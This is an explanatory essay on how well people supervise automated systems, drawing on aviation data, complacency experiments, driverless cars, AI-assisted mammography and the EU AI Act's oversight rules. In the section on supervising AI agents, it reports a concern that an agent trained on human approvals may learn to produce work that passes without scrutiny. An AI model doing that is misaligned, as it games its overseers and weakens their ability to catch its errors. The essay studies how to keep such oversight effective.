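Accident reports describe the times when supervision failed. In a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that this gives a distorted picture. Some people conclude that removing humans would make flying safer because analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, but this leaves out the accidents that pilots and controllers prevent. Airlines rarely collect data on these, and some interviewees were reluctant to report preventing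 an accident because they considered it part of the job.

Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to one that the statistician Abraham Wald worked on in the Second World War. The military wanted to armour its bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald pointed out that the armour should go where those aircraft had none, because bombers hit in those places had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite sample, because they examine the aircraft that were lost and see few of those that a crew saved.

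In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the pilots' union ALPA roughly estimated how many flights with a malfunction end safely for each accident. Observers had found that pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, and there were about 629,000 successful flights for each accident from 2007 to 2016. That gives nearly 126,000 successful flights with a malfunction per accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there are about 157,000 such flights for each accident involving human error.

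ALPA overstates the case by describing all of these as interventions that kept flights safe, though the point about missing data is still valid. Many malfunctions are minor, and most would not have caused a crash even if the pilots had responded badly. The figure also doesn't show how often pilots discovered a fault by monitoring, since an alarm may have alerted them.

An accident report can show that a supervisor had an outdated job, but not how many others with the same job worked safely or caught a failure in time. A proper test of the lag explanation would compare workplaces that redesigned the job with similar ones that didn't, including workplaces that never had an accident.

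### Aviation's accident record

Airbus's analysis covers Western-built passenger and cargo jets and groups them by cockpit technology. It gives each group's fatal accident rate as a ten-year average. The figures for the two older groups date from when those aircraft were leaving wide use.

| Jets | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| Early jets, from 1952 | 2.45 |
| More integrated autopilots, from 1964 | 1.11 |
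| Flight management computers, from 1980 | 0.14 |
| Fly-by-wire, from 1988 | 0.04 |

These rates already include any accidents that complacency caused, so if automation accounts for even part of the net improvement, it has prevented more deaths than it has caused. The decline in loss-of-control accidents suggests that it does. Fly-by-wire computers normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, and Airbus's *Accident Rates* reports that fatal loss-of-control accidents were 91% less frequent in fly-by-wire jets than in the previous group. Air France 447, also a fly-by-wire jet, had lost that protection.

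Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fly-by-wire flights in 2025. It also credits regulation, training and safety culture, and its figures can't separate their effects from those of the technology. Airbus left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people in a fly-by-wire Boeing 787, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. Including it would not close the gap. Fly-by-wire jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so the crash would add less than 0.05 accidents per million flights to their ten-year rate.

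A broader count gives a higher rate of about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, still far below the rates of the older jets. New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives the airline association's total for 2025 as eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, including the Air India crash.

The benefit probably depends on the kind of automation. A computer that prevents stalls steps in when the pilot makes a mistake and doesn't need to be watched in normal operation, but an autopilot does the pilot's task and leaves the pilot to watch it. Likewise, in cars, automatic emergency braking clearly reduces crashes, whereas the IIHS regards partial automation as a convenience rather than a safety feature, according to F&I and Showroom's *Partial Automation Doesn't Add to Safety* (2024). Aviation's record is good evidence for automation that steps in when people make mistakes,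 but less direct evidence for automation that people have to supervise.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, the nearest person may take the blame for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame instead, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

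One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Valves that staff had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and its other readings suggested there was too much water. The operators therefore shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

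Headlines blamed human error, but managers had told staff to test the valves in a way that saved time and money, and had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the blocked pipe. Elish argues that American news outlets likewise focused on the pilots of Air France 447, although the French investigators had also criticised training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

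Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability, so court outcomes are an indirect test. They point in different directions:

- In Tempe, only the operator faced charges. Within days of the crash, the police chief had said that Uber "would likely not be at fault". This fits the idea well in one respect, since Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. But the operator could have braked if she had been watching, so she had more control than the term implies.
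- In the Air France 447 case, the Paris appeal court convicted both companies and cleared the pilots of blame. It called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. The pilots had died, so prosecutors could not have charged them in any case.
- In the Benavides case, the jury put most of the fault on the driver but also held Tesla partly responsible. The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs, as CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* reports.

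The French conviction came 17 years after the crash. That is consistent with Elish's view that blame falls on the operator early, but three cases under different laws can't establish it.

If the person closest to the controls usually takes the blame, an employer has less reason to redesign the job, so the same weakness can remain after one accident and contribute to the next. That would help to explain the lag. Early accounts of complacency may also reflect who was closest to the controls, which is a reason to read them with care.

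### Supervising AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these findings to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to approve a stream of actions that they can't examine properly, grow tired of approving them, and lose the skills they need to judge the work. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce work that is easy to approve without scrutiny. The proposed remedies include working regularly without AI, rotating reviewers, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and ending output targets that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that better explanations would not be enough, because users rarely read explanations closely and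 may trust wrong ones. Their position paper does not test the remedies.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent's code was correct once, visibly failed the supplied checks once, and once passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but often tested something that could not reveal the problem. The improvement may reflect practice as well as feedback. The tasks were much smaller than real projects, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. Participants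 fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so a larger study is needed to test whether people relax this quickly.

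## Which changes to the human role have worked

The programmers who supervised an AI agent caught more hidden defects after they saw their own results. Researchers in Berlin had already based a training method on a similar idea, that people should see a machine fail before anything depends on their noticing the failure. This remedy has been tested directly in an experiment, unlike most rules on alarms and pilot monitoring.

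### Training with deliberate failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant, a spacecraft's life-support system that automatically regulated oxygen, pressure and temperature. When a part failed, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and suggested a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer's log showed what each person had looked at.

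The researchers could compare those clicks with the readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis. This gave them a standard for how much checking was enough, which Moray and Inagaki had said any proof of complacency requires.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen it fail checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But this training did not remove the danger completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of all participants followed it.

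Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained people with missed alarms instead. They warned 24 engineering students that a diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students but missed two of the ten faults for the other half, and the experimenter made sure that second group knew about the misses. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

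| | Trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19 | 14 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little, since most of the students who had only heard it overlooked the first fault the automation missed. They seem to have learned from that failure, because they did almost as well as the others on the second. Each group had only about ten people, so one student changes a percentage by about ten points, but the gap between the groups on the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance.

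The training did not carry over from one kind of failure to another. Students who had seen the aid miss faults searched harder for missed faults but trusted its diagnoses as much as before. In the team's earlier work, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not check the plant more when the aid raised no alarm. Training therefore has to include every kind of failure that matters. By the same logic, a driver who has seen a car lose track of its lane may still trust it to brake for a stopped truck.

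More checking would not have stopped every student from following the wrong diagnosis either. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey and colleagues later distinguished three ways people make this error: they may not look at all the evidence, may look but decide to believe the machine anyway, or may look without taking the evidence in. Training people to check more mainly addresses the first.

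Extra practice with a machine that works is a poor substitute for experiencing its failures. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that simple practice does not cure complacency. The students who had only a warning had practised with an aid that never failed, and they presumably learned that checking it was a waste of time.

Both Berlin experiments tested people soon after training, and nobody knows how long the benefit lasts in a job where real failures are years apart. An employer would probably have to keep planting failures. It would have to plant them where they can do no harm, such as on a simulator or among cases that a second person has already decided. Under the square-root rule for how often to check a machine, a supervisor would check twice as often if planted failures made failures seem four times as common.

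### Handing the task back at intervals

Another way to keep people watching is to have them do the task themselves occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. They ran three 30-minute sessions with the same tasks as the 1993 experiment, again with automation monitoring the engine gauges.

Midway through the second session, one group took over the gauges from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly took over, and a control group left the automation on throughout. All three groups had caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the automation resumed, both groups that had done manual work caught significantly more failures.

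This remedy would take only ten minutes in every 90, but a later study did not find the lasting benefit. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave students repeated five-minute periods of manual control. They caught more malfunctions and responded faster during these periods, but did no better once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, and with 54 students divided among six conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

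*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. People with adaptive automation did about 0.3 standard deviations better (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55) on measures related to safety, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures. At that difference, an average person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of people without it. The estimate is only indirect evidence for handing tasks back to people, because many adaptive systems also take work away from people who are overloaded, and some of the comparisons were with fully manual work.

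The trigger for the switch also seems to matter. In Johnson's analysis, automation that responded to the operator's state, such as a high workload, helped most. Automation that responded to poor performance helped least and least consistently, perhaps because operators experienced the switch as a correction. In the 1996 experiment, however, both methods worked, including the one applied only to poor performers.

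None of the 35 studies measured whether adaptive automation preserves skills over the long term. Two tested people on the manual task afterwards; one found no difference and the other a slight decline. The argument that periodic manual work counters skill loss is therefore still based mostly on reasoning.

Every switch also has a drawback, because the person needs time to work out what is going on and may make mistakes in the meantime. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* gives this as the reason that cycling between manual and automatic control is a problematic long-term strategy. The problem matters less when an employer can choose a quiet moment for the switch. A refinery could schedule an hour of manual control on a calm afternoon, but a car that handed back the steering at random would create the kind of takeover that drivers handle badly.

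### Cars that share the steering

Partial automation can keep the driver involved without handing over full control. Some systems keep assisting while the driver steers slightly to one side of the lane. Others stop steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel, and the driver may then have to switch them on again.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation systems from four carmakers. Ford's and Nissan's systems shared the steering with the driver, while General Motors' and Tesla's did not. They watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one video, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane.

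Owners of cars with shared steering were less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free past the trailer, by 40% when it was steady and 48% when it was weaving. They were also more likely to say they would steer away from it, by 26% and 29% respectively. The two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free on an empty road.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to step in when they know they will have to turn the system back on. Most owners believed that their car shared the steering, whether or not it did, so their habits may have adapted to the car without their realizing why.

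Each side of the comparison included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from people who buy Teslas in ways that affect their answers. The percentages are also relative, so they don't show how many drivers would behave differently. And the owners had already seen the hazard in a video when they described what they would do. Ford's BlueCruise shares the steering, but the driver in San Antonio was looking at a screen when a hazard appeared.

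### Deciding before the machine does

Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In medicine, the obvious remedy is for employers to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the change did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

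Suppose a doctor is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI is right about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 cases. The AI will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in eight, so a doctor who always keeps their own answer will do worse than one who always accepts the AI's. But the 26 cases include eight of the AI's ten mistakes, so a hospital can catch most of the AI's errors by having a second doctor recheck only the disagreements, about a quarter of all cases.

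Real mistakes overlap more than this, because a case that is hard for a doctor is often hard for software too. Still, the hospital can find these disagreements only if the doctor independently records a first answer. The hospital could also use these records to see whether doctors' unaided work was getting worse. A busy clinician could defeat the system by entering a hasty guess, so the hospital would need to allow time for a real first reading.

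### One radiologist or two

The largest trial of a redesigned job was in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, according to Lund University. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI.

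ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. If every woman's images previously had two readings, a 44% cut leaves an average of 1.12, so only about one woman in eight still had a second reader.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. It used this measure because finding more cancers does not prove that readers miss fewer dangerous ones, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

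| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that interval cancers did not become much more common, but not that they became rarer. The researchers also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI, but did not claim this as a proven effect.

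Even so, this is stronger evidence than the older mammography studies. Most women in the AI group had only one reader, who could have relaxed because the software had rated the images low-risk. If that had caused many missed cancers, they should have shown up later as interval cancers. The trial did not test how readers behaved when the AI was wrong, so some may well have been complacent. But the readers and the AI together found a larger share of cancers with far less labour.

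The result applies to one AI system and one country's screening programme. A clinic that drops its second reader without using a risk score to pick out the difficult cases would be making a different change from the one tested. The trial also can't show how well radiologists will read after ten years of working this way.

### Removing the driver

If people supervise reliable machines badly, one answer is to remove the supervisor from the car, as Waymo has done with its taxis. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes a September 2026 statement in which Waymo reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. The analysis covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. The reported reduction implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for comparable human drivers.

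This is the company's own analysis, but the IIHS reached a similar result in July with less data. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin seems to have been an exception, judging by Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Crash data on driverless cars are also much harder to sort through than data on human drivers, according to Hughes's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026).

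Both analyses compare driverless cars with people driving, not with people supervising automated cars, so they can't show what a supervisor in the front seat would have added. But they make it hard to argue that a car always needs one, particularly since the paid supervisor in Tempe spent a third of her driving time looking down.

Waymo's cars have had more difficulty on freeways. In April 2026 they drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times on two days, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On November 5 three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

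Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), adds that a widely shared video had shown a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

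An attentive person in the front seat would probably have noticed most of these closures, but a safety driver who had sat through thousands of uneventful miles might have been looking at a phone. California restricted where the machine may operate, which doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. A fault in shared software can affect every car in a fleet, so a company that removes its drivers needs people who look for patterns across all its cars and can stop the fleet quickly.

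### The remote assistant

Driverless cars have also created the job of remote assistant. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can send a request to a person in a remote centre, who looks at its camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car still does the driving. The job avoids the hours of watching an uneventful road that make people's minds wander.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the car to request help. If the car doesn't recognise a closure sign, the sign won't trigger a call, and the assistant may assume that all is well, as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms stopped. An assistant who does receive a call has to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds, without the context a driver would have picked up on the way.

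Staffing is also a problem, because many cars can need help at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some had to wait for an answer. The company acknowledged that the delays had added to congestion. The cars mostly waited safely, which gave the assistants time to respond but blocked streets. As with the greenhouse grower, there have to be enough assistants for the busiest hour rather than the average one, unless the cars can manage without them.

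### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Some regulators have allowed driverless taxis to operate without a human supervisor in the car. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Under Article 14, this oversight must aim to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

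The companies that supply the systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to a summary by Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override, reverse or disregard it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of AI to identify people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

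These duties cover several parts of a supervisor's job, particularly information, authority and training. Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. It also doesn't require testing whether overseers catch errors at a particular rate.

The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The article is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on how well people supervise.

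### Can people do what the law asks?

Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, thinks laws of this kind ask for oversight that people are mostly unable to provide. His 2022 article examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argued that these policies make matters worse, because they give agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and someone else to blame when the algorithms do harm.

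Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to present evidence that the use is appropriate and that its form of human oversight works. The public would be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this. They agree that oversight can fail easily, may sometimes be beyond human ability, and can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They argue that it can still work, but only if employers explicitly assign it to trained people who have enough time, a way to recognise errors and real power to intervene. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether someone was present.

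They also widen the meaning of oversight. A radiologist who corrects one AI report is overseeing in real time, but a hospital can also review hundreds of reports over several weeks and retrain or withdraw the system if its errors increase. MASAI's count of interval cancers is an example of such a review. Reviewing many cases answers part of Green's objection well, because it doesn't rely on someone noticing each error as it happens. It is a weaker answer where a single error can kill someone, since the review comes too late for that person. The framework is still a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

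The Berlin experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. Article 14 asks for overseers who are aware of automation bias, but every student in the missed-alarm experiment had heard a warning to cross-check the aid, and 80% of those who had only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Training with failures cut that figure to 18%, so people are not simply unable to catch such faults. The training did not help students catch the aid's wrong diagnosis, however, and about three quarters of the students missed it. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that its staff could catch wrong diagnoses before it could use that aid.
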